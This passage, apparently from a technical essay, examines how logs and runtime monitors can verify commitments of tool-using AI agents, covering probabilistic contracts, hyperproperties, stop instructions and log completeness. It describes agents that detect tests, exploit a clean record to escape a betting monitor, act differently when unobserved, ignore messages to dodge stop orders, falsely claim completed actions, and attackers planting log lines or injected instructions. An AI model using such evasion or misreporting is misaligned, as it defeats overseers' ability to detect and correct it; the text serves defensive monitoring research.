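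In the long run, the verdict becomes correct with probability 1 and the confidence grows without limit. This doesn't contradict the proof that no rule always settles on EACH, because the sequence of events in that proof has probability 0 in a finite chain. But Fischer needs the minimum probability p. Without it, a way out could be so improbable that its absence from the log is no evidence that it doesn't exist, and the ratio falls to 1.

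Estimating how often an agent ever delivers requires the same assumption. Every test run has to stop, and a run that ended without a report might have produced one later. If an agent is circling through the same states but has a one-in-a-billion chance per step of leaving them and delivering, it is certain to deliver eventually, but a log of a million steps will almost never show it. An operator who knows a minimum probability for any such exit and can see the agent's states can end a run once the agent has circled for so long that an exit would almost certainly have appeared.

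In 2022, Yang, Littman and Carbin proved which LTL objectives are learnable by reinforcement learning. An objective is learnable if a learner can find a nearly optimal strategy, with high probability, from a number of samples that doesn't depend on the unknown probabilities. This is possible exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the objective was met. "Deliver the report within 24 steps" qualifies, but NEVER, ONCE and EACH do not. If only finitely many kinds of event can occur at each step, the learnable objectives are the strongly monitorable commitments.

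### Probabilistic contracts for language-model agents

Several proposals from 2026 apply these ideas to language-model agents. Bhardwaj and colleagues divide an agent's rules into hard ones, such as NEVER, and soft ones, such as rules about tone. An agent "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" its contract over a session of fixed length if two statements each have a probability of at least p:

- The agent breaks no hard rule during the session.
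- Whenever the share of soft rules it follows drops below 1 − δ, the share returns to that level within k turns, and before the session ends.

With p = 0.95, δ = 0.2 and k = 3, an agent with ten soft rules may break up to two of them at any time. It may break more if it returns to two or fewer within three turns. Because the session and the recovery window both end, a session's log always shows whether the agent complied. Statistics are needed only to estimate how often it complies across sessions.

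Other papers define the same three numbers differently. *AgentAssay* (2026) requires the observed success rate to exceed p over k consecutive observations while a measure of drift stays below δ. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat 1 − δ as a confidence level. A log can settle a claim about an observed rate but not one about a probability, so an operator who adopts such a contract should write out the inequalities.

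Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers of checks, each with a contract that states the probability that its guarantee holds. In their example, a robot visits the residents of a care home. One layer checks the plan against instructions and policy, another checks the current conditions against those for which the robot is certified, and the third checks the robot's movements. If each layer works with a probability of 0.99, all three work with a probability of at least 0.97, no matter how their failures are related.

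The facts a rule refers to may also be uncertain. A monitor may have only a classifier's estimate of whether a document contains personal data. If it allows every document whose estimated risk is below 5%, an agent can send 20 documents with a risk of 2% each, and the chance that at least one contains personal data may be as high as 40%. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) therefore calculates a bound on the risk of the whole run.

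*E-valuator* (2025) applies probability to the verdict on a single run, rather than to the promise itself as these contracts do. A second model scores each step, and the monitor raises an alarm when the scores are at least 20 times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one. This limits false alarms to 5% of successful runs. In practice, the operator has to estimate these likelihoods from earlier runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that the limit then holds only with high probability, since the earlier runs may be unrepresentative.

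### When runs are not independent

The 1% bound from 300 clean runs depends on the runs being independent. If they use the same model, the same prompt and nearly identical invoices, one hidden flaw could make them all fail. In the extreme case, where all the runs succeed or fail together, 300 successes provide no more evidence than one. With one success, the upper bound on the failure rate is 95% at 95% confidence.

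The betting test doesn't require outcomes to be independent, but the claim it tests must be about the chance of each outcome given all the earlier ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a single coin toss that decides whether all tasks succeed or all fail. Before the toss, each task has a 50% chance of success, but an operator who tests the claim that this chance is at most 50% will reject it with probability 1/2, because all the tasks succeed in half of cases. After the first success, the chance of the next is 100%, so the claim about chances given the past was false.

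An agent is less useful as a reviewer if it tends to fail on the same tasks as the agent it checks. In an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, two copies of the same model worked on 6,000 tasks, and both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one did. Suppose an agent and its reviewer each fail on 10% of payments. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of payments. With the overlap from the experiment, both would fail on about 9.5%, so the reviewer would catch only about 5% of the agent's failures. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing that model from a different company made no significant further difference.

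When every step in a chain must succeed, this kind of dependence helps, because the failures occur on the same tasks and leave more tasks with none. Multiplying the steps' success rates therefore underestimates the chain's reliability.

### When the agent changes

Test results describe the agent as it was when the operator tested it. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the operator has to estimate all the probabilities again from new runs after an update to the underlying model. Behavior can also shift without an update, for instance when users start making different requests.

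A certificate from the betting test shows that the agent's chance of success was above the threshold at some point, but not that it still is, because the test rejects only the claim that the chance was never above it. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore make their certificates permanent, and in one check their software kept a certificate in force through 340 consecutive failures. That is correct for the claim they test, but an operator deciding whether to use the agent today needs to know whether its chance of success is above the threshold now.

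*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring after release as *change-point detection*, which means noticing departures from normal behavior quickly without too many false alarms. These aims conflict, especially for small changes. In the comparison in *Who Drifted*, a classical detector calibrated to limit false alarms missed a subtle change, while an e-process detected every change within its budget of observations. The paper also warns that when a language model grades the agent's work, an apparent change in the agent may be a change in the grader.

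### Agents that choose when to fail

An agent that can recognize a test could behave well in all 300 runs and pay without approval afterwards. The bound of 1% would be correct for the tests but would not apply to real use. This can also happen without any intent, if the agent fails only on invoices above a million euros and the tests contain none. An auditor can search for such cases. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops tests that keep their error rate even if the auditor chooses each new case based on earlier results, but the auditor still has to think of the right kind of case.

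An agent can also use a good record to hide later failures from the monitor. In the betting test for late answers, 100 on-time answers reduce the capital to about 0.00000003, so the agent can then be late 14 times in a row without triggering an alarm. Starting a new test every week would limit this, but the 5% error rate would then apply to each week separately.

Random inspections work better against such an agent, because the operator supplies the randomness. Suppose someone has to check by hand whether each approval is genuine, and has time to check only 10% of payments. If the operator chooses them at random after the agent has paid, each unapproved payment has a 90% chance of escaping inspection. The chance that 29 unapproved payments all escape is 4.7%, whatever the agent's motives and whenever it makes them, as long as it can't predict or influence the choice.

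## Commitments that no single log can settle

A statistical monitor uses many runs, but it usually judges each run by itself and then counts the failures. This doesn't work for commitments whose violations can't be seen in any single run. Suppose the office agent also screens job applications, each in a separate session, and promises to treat similar applicants the same way. It rejects an applicant with six years of experience. The log doesn't show a violation, because an agent that rejects everyone with six years of experience could produce the same log and keep the promise. The agent breaks its promise if it would have invited the same applicant under a different name, and the operator needs a second log to see that.

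### Conditions on sets of traces

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe a system by the set of all traces it can produce. A property is a set of traces, and a *hyperproperty* is a set of such sets. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all its traces is a member of that hyperproperty. NEVER can be rewritten as the hyperproperty containing every set in which no trace has an unapproved payment.

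The promise to treat like applicants alike can't be expressed as a property, meaning a set of allowed traces. An agent that rejects everybody and an agent that invites everybody both keep the promise, so the property would have to contain all the traces of both. A third agent breaks the promise by rejecting Anna and inviting Amina, who has the same qualifications. But each of its traces is also a trace of one of the first two agents, so it would satisfy the property.

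The evidence for or against a hyperproperty is a finite set of logs. The set grows when an existing log gets longer or the agent starts a new run. A set of logs refutes a commitment if the agent has broken it no matter how the set grows. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *hypersafety* if some finite set of logs refutes it whenever a system violates it, and *hyperliveness* if no finite set of logs can refute it. They prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety hyperproperty and a hyperliveness hyperproperty. Alpern and Schneider had already proved the analogous result for properties.

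A hyperproperty is called *k-safety* if k logs are always enough to prove any violation. Ordinary safety properties correspond to 1-safety. Suppose a system splits a password into three shares and must not reveal all three across its runs. It might reveal one share per run, so the operator may need three logs to prove a violation. If the number of shares has no limit, no fixed number of logs is always enough, but each violation can still be proved from some finite set of logs.

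### Treating like applicants alike

The equal-treatment promise is a 2-safety property. Two logs that agree on the relevant inputs but differ in the decision refute it, whatever the agent does later. No number of logs can confirm it, since the next pair of applicants may be treated differently. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018) prove that the same limit on confirmation applies to every commitment of the form "any k runs are related in a given way", except those that all possible runs satisfy.

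A monitor for this promise must store the decision for each combination of relevant inputs that has appeared, so its memory grows with the variety of applicants. If the promise were that all applicants get the same decision, the monitor would only need to keep the first log and compare later ones with it.

The number of logs needed to refute a commitment also depends on where one log ends. If the agent handled all applications in one long session, both decisions would be in the same log, and equal treatment within that session would be an ordinary safety property. *Monitoring Hyperproperties by Combining Static Analysis and Runtime Verification*, by Bonakdarpour, Sánchez and Gerardo Schneider, makes a similar point about the rule that two processes must never be in their critical sections together. The rule is a property if one log covers both processes, but a hyperproperty if each process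 keeps its own log. An operator can therefore merge the logs of separate sessions to look for a breach, but a guard that sees only one session at a time will still miss it.

Someone must also decide which inputs are relevant. If the company filled the post between the two applications, the different decisions may be fair. An operator can rule out such explanations by giving two copies of the agent applications that differ only in the name.

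A language model that samples its outputs may, by chance, decide differently on two identical applications, and the strict promise counts this as a breach. An operator who objects only to the influence of the name would instead require that the probability of an invitation not depend on the name. Two logs can't refute that version, so the operator needs many pairs of logs and a statistical test. There are also other ways to define "alike". *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) says that fairness arguably falls under the general definition of a hyperproperty, but that a specification language covering fairness, privacy and explainability together is still out of reach.

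### Behaving the same whether or not anyone is watching

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran the full emission controls only during them. Researchers had exposed the difference by comparing laboratory results with measurements taken on the road with portable equipment. *Runtime Verification of Hyperproperties for Deterministic Programs* (Pinisetty, Schneider and Sands) lists this kind of hidden behavior, called "software doping", among the policies naturally expressed as safety hyperproperties.

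A logged run can count as unobserved if the agent has no sign that it is being watched. The cars on the road were unobserved only in this sense, since their software had no sign of a test. The commitment is then that if two runs have the same task and the same inputs, apart from signs that someone is watching, the agent takes the same actions in both. Like equal treatment, this is 2-safety, with the signs of observation in place of the applicant's name. If the commitment is instead about runs that nobody records, the operator never gets the second log, so no pair of logs can refute it.

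For an agent that acts partly at random, one might try a weaker version:

*For every run without signs of observation, there is a run with such signs in which the agent takes the same actions.*

One such commitment is that the agent does nothing in private that it might not also do in public. This has the same structure as a classic definition of *noninterference* in computer security, which Clarkson and Schneider state as a hyperproperty. The definition requires that for every run of a system, there is another run without secret inputs that looks the same to users without access to secrets.

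### When every run needs a partner

Suppose the operator has 10,000 logs, and one of them shows an unapproved payment in a run without signs of observation. No log with signs of observation shows the same actions. This doesn't refute the weaker version, because the agent might still take those actions in a later observed run. Nor would the logs confirm the commitment if every unobserved run so far matched an observed one, since the next unobserved run may contain new actions.

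The same holds for any finite set of logs. Such a set could come from an agent that can produce every possible trace, in which case every run has a partner, or from an agent with one more, unobserved run whose actions match no observed run. EACH has the same structure if we treat each run as a request and its partner as the answer, with no deadline for the answer.

Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, determine exactly when this happens for commitments that compare a run with its partner step by step. No set of logs, however it grows, leads to a verdict if and only if two conditions hold:

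- At least one state is not a suitable match for itself. Otherwise every run could be its own partner, and the agent would keep the commitment automatically.
- Every state has some suitable match. Otherwise a single log that reached a state without one would refute the commitment.

The weaker version meets both conditions if each state records an action and whether there are signs of observation. No state matches itself, because one state in a matching pair must have signs of observation and the other must not. Every state has a match, which records the same action but differs in whether there are signs of observation.

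Commitments of this kind can also fail when an agent becomes more restricted. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system arbitrarily outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. An updated version that always outputs the secret bit reveals the secret, even though the old version could already do everything the new one does. Removing behavior can't make an agent break NEVER or the equal-treatment promise, but it can break this kind of commitment by removing the partner that another run needs.

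### What a monitor can add to the logs

The first definition of monitorability for hyperproperties does not assume any knowledge of the system. Bonakdarpour and colleagues report that Agrawal and Bonakdarpour called a commitment monitorable for violation if every finite set of logs can be extended to a set that refutes the commitment. This definition applies BLS monitorability to sets of logs, but only considers refutation. Agrawal and Bonakdarpour's method covers commitments about all runs, such as equal treatment, and commitments that only require certain runs to exist, but not commitments that combine the two.

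Finkbeiner and colleagues add a limit on the number of runs. If the operator will retire the agent after 100 sessions, no partner can appear after the last session, so the monitor can then check whether every run has a partner.

Stucki and colleagues add knowledge of which runs the program can produce. They apply it to data minimization, the principle in European privacy law that an organization should collect only data it needs. In their version, for any two values of an input there must be some choice of the other inputs for which the output differs. Consider a program that takes two numbers and returns the first. Given 1 and 1 it returns 1, and given 1 and 2 it also returns 1. Based on these runs alone, the second number may still matter in some other case. An analysis of the code shows that it never does, and together with the two runs this refutes the commitment. Because no algorithm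 can do this analysis for every program, the monitor sometimes has to return an inconclusive result. *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (Correnson, Niessen and colleagues, 2025) describes the general difficulty for testers, who need both a run and a proof that no other run matches it as the commitment requires.

Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, let the specification supply the runs that an observed run could match. A function called a *generator* constructs these runs, and the monitor compares each observed run with them. If they include every run the system could produce, an observed run that matches none of them is a proven breach. If they also include runs that the system can't produce, the monitor may miss breaches but raises no false alarms.

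Such a set would be of little use for a language-model agent. A model that samples from all possible next words gives nearly every sequence of actions some tiny probability, so nearly every run has a possible partner. An agent could make unapproved payments in half of its unobserved runs and in one in a billion of its observed runs and still satisfy the weaker version, even though the operator cares about the difference between those two frequencies.

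A monitor can sometimes construct the partner itself instead of getting it from the agent. In Chalupa and colleagues' second example, operations that overlap in time must give the same results as they would if run one at a time in some order, and the monitor can construct the possible orders. An employer could similarly publish a scoring rule and require the agent's decision on every application to match it. A single log can refute that commitment. But the commitment is stronger than equal treatment, since an agent that consistently applied a different rule would break it.

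### A leak that shows only in pairs

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies hyperproperties to language-model agents. In its main example, a scheduling assistant may tell others when its user is free, but what it discloses must not depend on why the user is busy. In one run, the user is busy with an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slots are free but the user is busy with a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is acceptable on its own, but together they show that the offer varied with the reason the user was busy.

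Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any breach of this kind. Every run could have come from a compliant assistant, so an alarm on any run could be false. For assistants that act at random, comparing runs can't give certainty either, because any finite sample could have come from an assistant that leaks or from one that doesn't.

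They also had nine language models judge the example one step at a time, in ten variants with three repetitions each. Eight never blocked a step, and the ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in 3 of its 30 trials, compared with 1 of 30 in a harmless control. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the pair every time and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials. The first result is weak evidence about the models' judgment, since the individual steps contained nothing to object to. A flagged pair also doesn't prove a harmful leak, because the assistant might have chosen between two free slots at random.

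In 80 episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pandey and colleagues varied only the hidden reason and found no such leak, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.7% on the leak rate for this task. They had found a leak in their first analysis, but when they read the outputs, they saw that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions and that their software had counted a word whose phrasing happened to differ. The result of a paired comparison therefore depends on how "the same behavior" is defined.

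Some failures that escape a check of individual steps can be detected from a single complete log. In another of their experiments, Qwen3-30B, in 22 of 60 runs, shared calendar details that were each permitted but together exceeded the user's consent. A guard that kept a running total of what had been shared prevented all of these breaches.

Withholding information from the agent can also make the comparison unnecessary. If the assistant sees only which slots are free, its offer can't depend on why the others aren't. An employer can likewise remove names from applications, although a school or a hobby may still hint at who the applicant is. Removing every sign that an agent is being observed is harder, because the operator doesn't know which details the agent might treat as a sign.

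### Promises about an instruction that never comes

Suppose the office agent promises, "If you tell me to stop, I will stop within a minute." This is a safety property, and a log that shows the agent still working two minutes after the instruction refutes it. But if nobody tells the agent to stop, it cannot break the promise, and its log can be the same whether or not it would have obeyed. A year without a breach is then no evidence that the agent would stop.

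An operator usually wants to know whether an agent would defy an instruction, even if nobody ever gives it. The answer depends on all the traces the agent can produce, including those in which somebody gives the instruction. A single log can refute the commitment in this sense too, but only if somebody gives the instruction in that log.

An operator can produce such a log by running a deliberate trial. The operator can also save the agent's state and run two copies, one with the instruction to stop and one without, to check that the instruction made the agent stop. Without the second copy, an agent that stopped because it had just finished its work would look obedient.

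To apply trial results to real use, the operator has to assume that the agent responds to a real stop instruction as it does to a trial. This is the commitment to behave the same whether or not it is observed, and logs can refute it but not confirm it. The operator can rely on this assumption less by giving real stop instructions at random moments during ordinary work, so that the agent has no separate class of trials to recognize. The results then apply to ordinary moments, but they are weaker evidence of how the agent would respond to an instruction to shut down for good, or to one that arrives halfway through a large bank transfer.

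The agent may also be able to prevent the condition that triggers a commitment from arising. If it stops reading its messages, a monitor that counts only instructions the agent has read will never find a breach. The operator can start the one-minute limit when the instruction is sent, or require the agent to acknowledge a test message every hour, which can be checked from any log with a running clock.

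### What would show whether single logs are enough

An operator can partly assess, without an experiment, whether a single log can settle a commitment. The test is whether every log of an agent that breaks the commitment could also come from an agent that keeps it. For NEVER the answer is no, because no compliant agent produces a log with an unapproved payment. For equal treatment across separate sessions the answer is yes, so even a better single-log monitor could not establish that an agent broke the commitment.

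How much this matters in practice depends on how often agents break such commitments. An auditor could take real applications, replay them with only the name changed, and count the breaches that a single-log monitor missed. Frequent breaches would show that the operator needs paired checks, but if breaches were rare across many tasks and models, single logs might be enough for most purposes, at least until the next update. The 80 scheduling episodes are only a start, since they cover one model and one task.

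To test whether an agent behaves differently when observed, the operator could tell it truthfully, in a randomly chosen half of its real tasks, that a person will review the log. Because the choice is random, a large difference in behavior between the halves would be strong evidence that the notice caused it. If there is no difference, the agent may be ignoring the notice, or it may assume that someone reviews the other half too.

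## Whether the logs of today's AI agents hold enough for a verdict

So far we have assumed that the log is complete and accurate, and that its entries use the same terms as the commitment. To check NEVER, for example, a monitor needs entries for approvals and payments that name the invoice. Real agents leave a record of messages and tool calls, so someone has to work out which calls were payments and whether anybody approved them.

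### Replaying recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tests how well this works on runs that other researchers had recorded. Most of them come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks such as banking and email while an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. Another 483 come from STAC, a collection of attacks in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads up to a harmful one. The study applied an existing monitor, MonPoly, to these records and ran no agents itself.

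The study uses five rules of the same form as NEVER. Each forbids one kind of action without earlier approval: deleting, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. A program sorted tools into these five kinds by keywords in their names, such as "delete" or "transfer", and recognized approvals by words such as "confirm".

When the agent was GPT-4o, at least one rule flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 29.3% of the 123 runs that contained no attack. On STAC, which has no harmless runs, the rules flagged 71.8% of the attacks. A second, independently developed monitor flagged the same STAC attacks.

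The study doesn't report precision, the share of alarms that are correct, because it depends on how common attacks are. If 1% of an operator's runs contained a successful attack and the rest contained none, only about 2.4% of alarms would be correct at these rates.

The false alarms occur because the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so the rule about money flags every payment. A list of forbidden keywords would do the same. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work often involves payments, the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% and 11.1%. The study concludes that the value of formal monitoring depends as much on what the records contain as on the range of rules the logic can state. NEVER is a safety property whatever the log contains, but a monitor can't tell a breach from ordinary work unless the log records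 approvals.

Sorting tools by name also causes errors. An early version of the program treated the letters "ack" as a sign of approval, so it counted tools for the messaging service Slack as approvals. It also misclassified some tools that only look things up. Correcting both errors raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. In one STAC attack, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes the entry. The rules raise no alarm because they count the call to "confirm_for_deletion" as an approval. But the agent made that call itself, and the tool's name doesn't show that anyone agreed.

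### Why the approvals are missing

In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone. It cannot propose a payment and wait for an answer, so the logs contain no such approvals for even a better program to find. STAC has several user messages per attack, and 8.1% of its 483 attacks contain a message that gives permission for something, but the permission comes before the harmful step in only 3 of them.

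τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C, is different because its written policies tell the agent to ask before it changes anything. Of 1,980 recorded runs, 52.5% contain a message in which the user gives permission before the agent makes a change. Approvals are therefore not especially hard to record. An operator who adds an "approval" column to the log will find it empty, though, unless the agent has to stop and ask.

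AgentDojo and STAC don't record clock times, and neither does R-Judge, a third collection that the study examined, so nobody can check EACH-24 on these records. To test rules with time limits, the researchers had to write their own logs. One rule allowed an agent to export data only if the user had consented within the last 24 hours. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. This shows that the logic can express such a rule, but not how often real agents would break it.

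### History that an attacker can write

Some rules about the past do work on the AgentDojo records. In one pair of banking runs, the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, it pays a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the attacked run, it pays an account number that appears only in an email. A rule that looks at each call separately can't distinguish these payments.

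*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* therefore tests a rule that flags a payment only if the payee has not appeared earlier as the sender or recipient in a structured account record. Compared with flagging every unapproved payment, this rule reduced false alarms on the banking tasks from 44.0% to 24.0% of harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but across the recorded runs of all models, the rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless banking runs.

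The weakness is that an attacker can write part of the history. The researchers added one line to each of the 403 runs the monitor had flagged, naming the attacker's account in the format of an account record. The monitor then accepted the payee as known in 94% of them. The researchers fixed this by counting a payee as known only if it appears in the response to a lookup the agent made. After that, no planted line worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the bank's lookup tool could still defeat the rule. The two versions give the same results on records that nobody has tampered with, so an operator who tests only on such records won't discover that the original is unsafe.

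### Missing and altered entries

Entries can also be wrong without an attacker. According to *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026), if two histories look the same to a monitor but call for different verdicts, no monitor with that view of events can be right about both. If this never happens, some monitor with that view can always give the right verdict. For example, if the entries don't say which task an approval belongs to, a payment approved for this task may look the same as one approved only for another.

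*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* studies four kinds of log error: an entry may be lost, changed into a different entry, swapped with its neighbor or duplicated. A verdict is *trustworthy* if, whenever the monitor reaches it from the faulty log, the correct log would also support it. The table applies this definition to NEVER, using the earlier automaton in which each approval covers one payment.

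| What happened | What the log contains | Correct verdict | Monitor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 17, pay 17 | Pay 17 | Unknown | Refuted |
| Pay 17 | Nothing | Refuted | Unknown |
| Approve 17, pay 17 | Pay 17, approve 17 | Unknown | Refuted |
| Approve 17, pay 17 | Approve 17, pay 17, pay 17 | Unknown | Refuted |

The first two rows show that if entries can get lost, neither "refuted" nor "unknown" is trustworthy for NEVER. A lost approval makes a compliant agent appear to have broken its commitment, and a lost payment hides a breach. EACH-24 has the same problem with lost answers and lost requests. ONCE is less affected, because a logged delivery shows that the agent delivered the report, whatever else is missing. But if the delivery entry is lost, the verdict stays "unknown" even after the report has arrived. Lost entries don't affect the verdict on EACH, which is "unknown"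 for every log.

Altered entries are worse for ONCE, because the only "report delivered" entry may originally have recorded something else. The framework includes a proof that if up to *l* entries may have changed, a log must contain *k* + *l* occurrences of an event to establish that it happened at least *k* times. If one entry may be wrong, the monitor therefore needs two deliveries in the log to confirm ONCE. Likewise, if each payment entry records whether the payment had approval, the monitor needs two unapproved payments in the log to refute NEVER, so a real breach that happened only once goes unproven.

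### Promises that the setup already rules out

A record of messages and tool calls may also leave out what the agent was able to do. Suppose a chatbot without tools tells a user, "I'll remind you tomorrow." The chatbot runs only when the user writes, so it can't send a reminder. A monitor with a description of this setup can refute the promise as soon as the chatbot makes it, because the log is already a bad prefix relative to that system. Without the description, the monitor has to wait until the next day ends to report a breach. The description also lets it refute "I'll get back to you", which no log alone could refute because the promise has no deadline.

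This verdict assumes that the chatbot promised to act without a further message from the user, and that nobody gives it a scheduler overnight.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, measured how often models make such promises. They collected 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries, and remembering something for next time. The models answered these in five setups:

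- no tools
- basic tools, such as a clock and a document search
- basic tools and a scheduler
- basic tools and a memory that lasts between sessions
- basic tools and a way to pass requests to human staff

Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters gave 23,440 responses, half of them to prompts that described the setup. GPT-6.1 Sol answered the same requests in a separate run. A response failed if it promised something impossible, promised something possible without making the required tool call, or claimed to have done something that no tool call had done.

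Without tools or a description of the setup, the open-weight models failed in 45.9% of responses. In 37.2% they made an impossible promise, and in 8.7% they claimed an action that never happened, such as having set a reminder. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, made no false claims, and usually told the user that it couldn't do the task.

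The failure rates depend heavily on where the requests came from. Without tools, the open-weight models failed on 51.7% of the requests built from the researchers' own templates, which made up just over half of the total, and on 26.2% of those taken from real voice-assistant commands.

With a scheduler, the open-weight models failed in 14.8% of responses. They made no call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, not counting replies that mainly asked for a missing detail such as the time. The abstract says that promises without the needed call "remain in every model", but Gemma 4 12B made none in this setup, and the rate for GPT-6.1 Sol was 1.2%.

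Unlike a missing scheduler, a missing call doesn't strictly refute a promise. If the user writes again before the reminder is due, the agent will run and can still schedule it. A call doesn't confirm the promise either, since Tang and colleagues checked only that the agent called the right kind of tool, and a reminder set for the wrong day would pass.

### Three fixes and their costs

Tang and colleagues tried three ways to reduce these failures. The first adds a few facts about the setup to the prompt, for example that the agent can't act between messages. The second adds instructions, including one never to promise a later action the agent has not scheduled. The third runs an automatic checker on each finished reply and has the model rewrite any that fail. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the open-weight models. "Needless refusals" are refusals of requests the agent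 could have carried out.

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the setup | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting worked best, but it requires an extra check of every reply, and with the memory setup it raised needless refusals by 5.0 points. It also doesn't change the tool calls, so a user who asked for a reminder still doesn't get one, but now learns that there won't be one.

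The checker makes mistakes. GPT-6.1 Sol extracts the promises from each reply, and fixed rules then compare them with the setup. GPT-6.1 Sol also judges the rest of the reply, so it graded its own answers in the separate run. Against 400 human labels, the checker found 92% of failures, but only 69% of the replies it flagged were failures. Most often, it mistook a polite refusal or a question for a promise. Discounting all false flags without adding missed failures lowers the rate from 45.9% to 31.5%.

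This qualifies the view that knowledge of the agent can replace a deadline. Once the promise is clear, checking it against the setup is nearly mechanical, but someone still has to decide whether a sentence is a promise. An operator who uses such a checker to estimate a breach rate has to allow for the checker's errors as well as random variation, and testing more runs reduces only the random variation.

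### Why an agent's own account is not a log

When the open-weight models had a memory tool, 10.4% of their responses claimed a completed action that no tool call had performed, typically saving a user's preference. A monitor that treated these claims as log entries would confirm commitments the agent had not kept. For example, an office agent could satisfy ONCE by writing "I have sent the report" without sending it.

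Tang and colleagues cite three other studies from 2026 with similar findings. Shi and colleagues found that models break public promises when doing so benefits them. Smyth and colleagues studied agents that report work they did not finish, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied agents whose written reports diverge from their action logs. In these cases, unlike that of the chatbot's reminder, the agent could have done what it said, so only a separate record of its actions can show whether it did.

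Ferrando notes that a model's statement that an action was approved is not evidence that it was. For an invoice, the log entry recording the approval should come from the system in which the manager approved it.

Even a genuine tool call records only an attempt. The bank may reject a payment, or a monitor may block it. Ferrando considers a monitor that enters a permanent violation state when an agent attempts something without approval. If the monitor blocks everything from then on, it will also reject later payments that the manager has approved. Ferrando proposes keeping the failed attempt in the audit record but judging each new action by whether it is allowed given what has actually happened. For NEVER, the monitor would then count a payment as made only when the bank confirms it. For ONCE, it would need a receipt from the system that received the report, since an email can bounce.

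### Whether agents carry out delayed tasks

Agents also fail to carry out delayed tasks that they are able to do. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests this in a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent continues some everyday activity and decides whether any of its delayed tasks is due, such as taking medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. The week has 81 scored tasks, and 11 announcements cancel or change earlier instructions. For some tasks, the agent has to check a source such as its email to find out that they are due.

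The score, Set-F1, counts the tasks the agent did when they were due (TP), the actions it took when they were not due (FP) and the due tasks it failed to do (FN):

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

An agent that did 50 of the 81 tasks on time and took 20 wrong actions would score 100/151, or 66%. Acting at every step would not help, because the wrong actions would lower the score.

Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight configurations. The best configuration let the agent choose whether to receive periodic nudges to check for changes, and averaged 65.1% across the models. In the abstract, this figure is GPT-5.4's score, but in the detailed results GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that configuration. Automatic nudges every 30 minutes raised the share of tasks agents found whose cue was hidden in a source other than the clock from 10.0% to 15.8%. But the eight models' wrong actions also rose from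 178 to 489, and the average score fell to 57.8%.

Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, later built a memory system that keeps a list of pending intentions and removes each one once the agent acts on it or the user withdraws it. It scored between 70.1% and 76.2% with five models, below GPT-5.4's result. With GPT-4o, it raised the score from 47.8% to 70.1%. For the two Claude models, the evaluator also gave the system feedback after each simulated day, so those scores are not directly comparable with the original ones. Both papers tested models older than today's strongest, so their figures probably understate what current agents can do.

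The agents in PM-Bench had nothing to gain by waiting, so their missed tasks suggest lapses of memory or attention rather than rational procrastination. A daily penalty for delay would correct rational procrastination, but a reminder when a task falls due may help such agents more.

PM-Bench can score every task because its simulator records when each one is due and whether the user has canceled it. An office log often lacks this information. If the user asks an agent to share some slides after the manager approves them, a monitor can't tell whether the agent is late unless the log also includes the approval.

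### What the log needs for each commitment

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* proposes twelve fields for every log entry: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, the object, the recipient, the source of the information, an approval number, a session number, the state before the action, the state after it, and whether the content comes from a trusted system. The running examples need different fields.

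| Commitment | What the log needs | What it can then establish |
|---|---|---|
| NEVER | Every completed payment by any route, and every approval with its approver, invoice and amount, in the right order | A breach |
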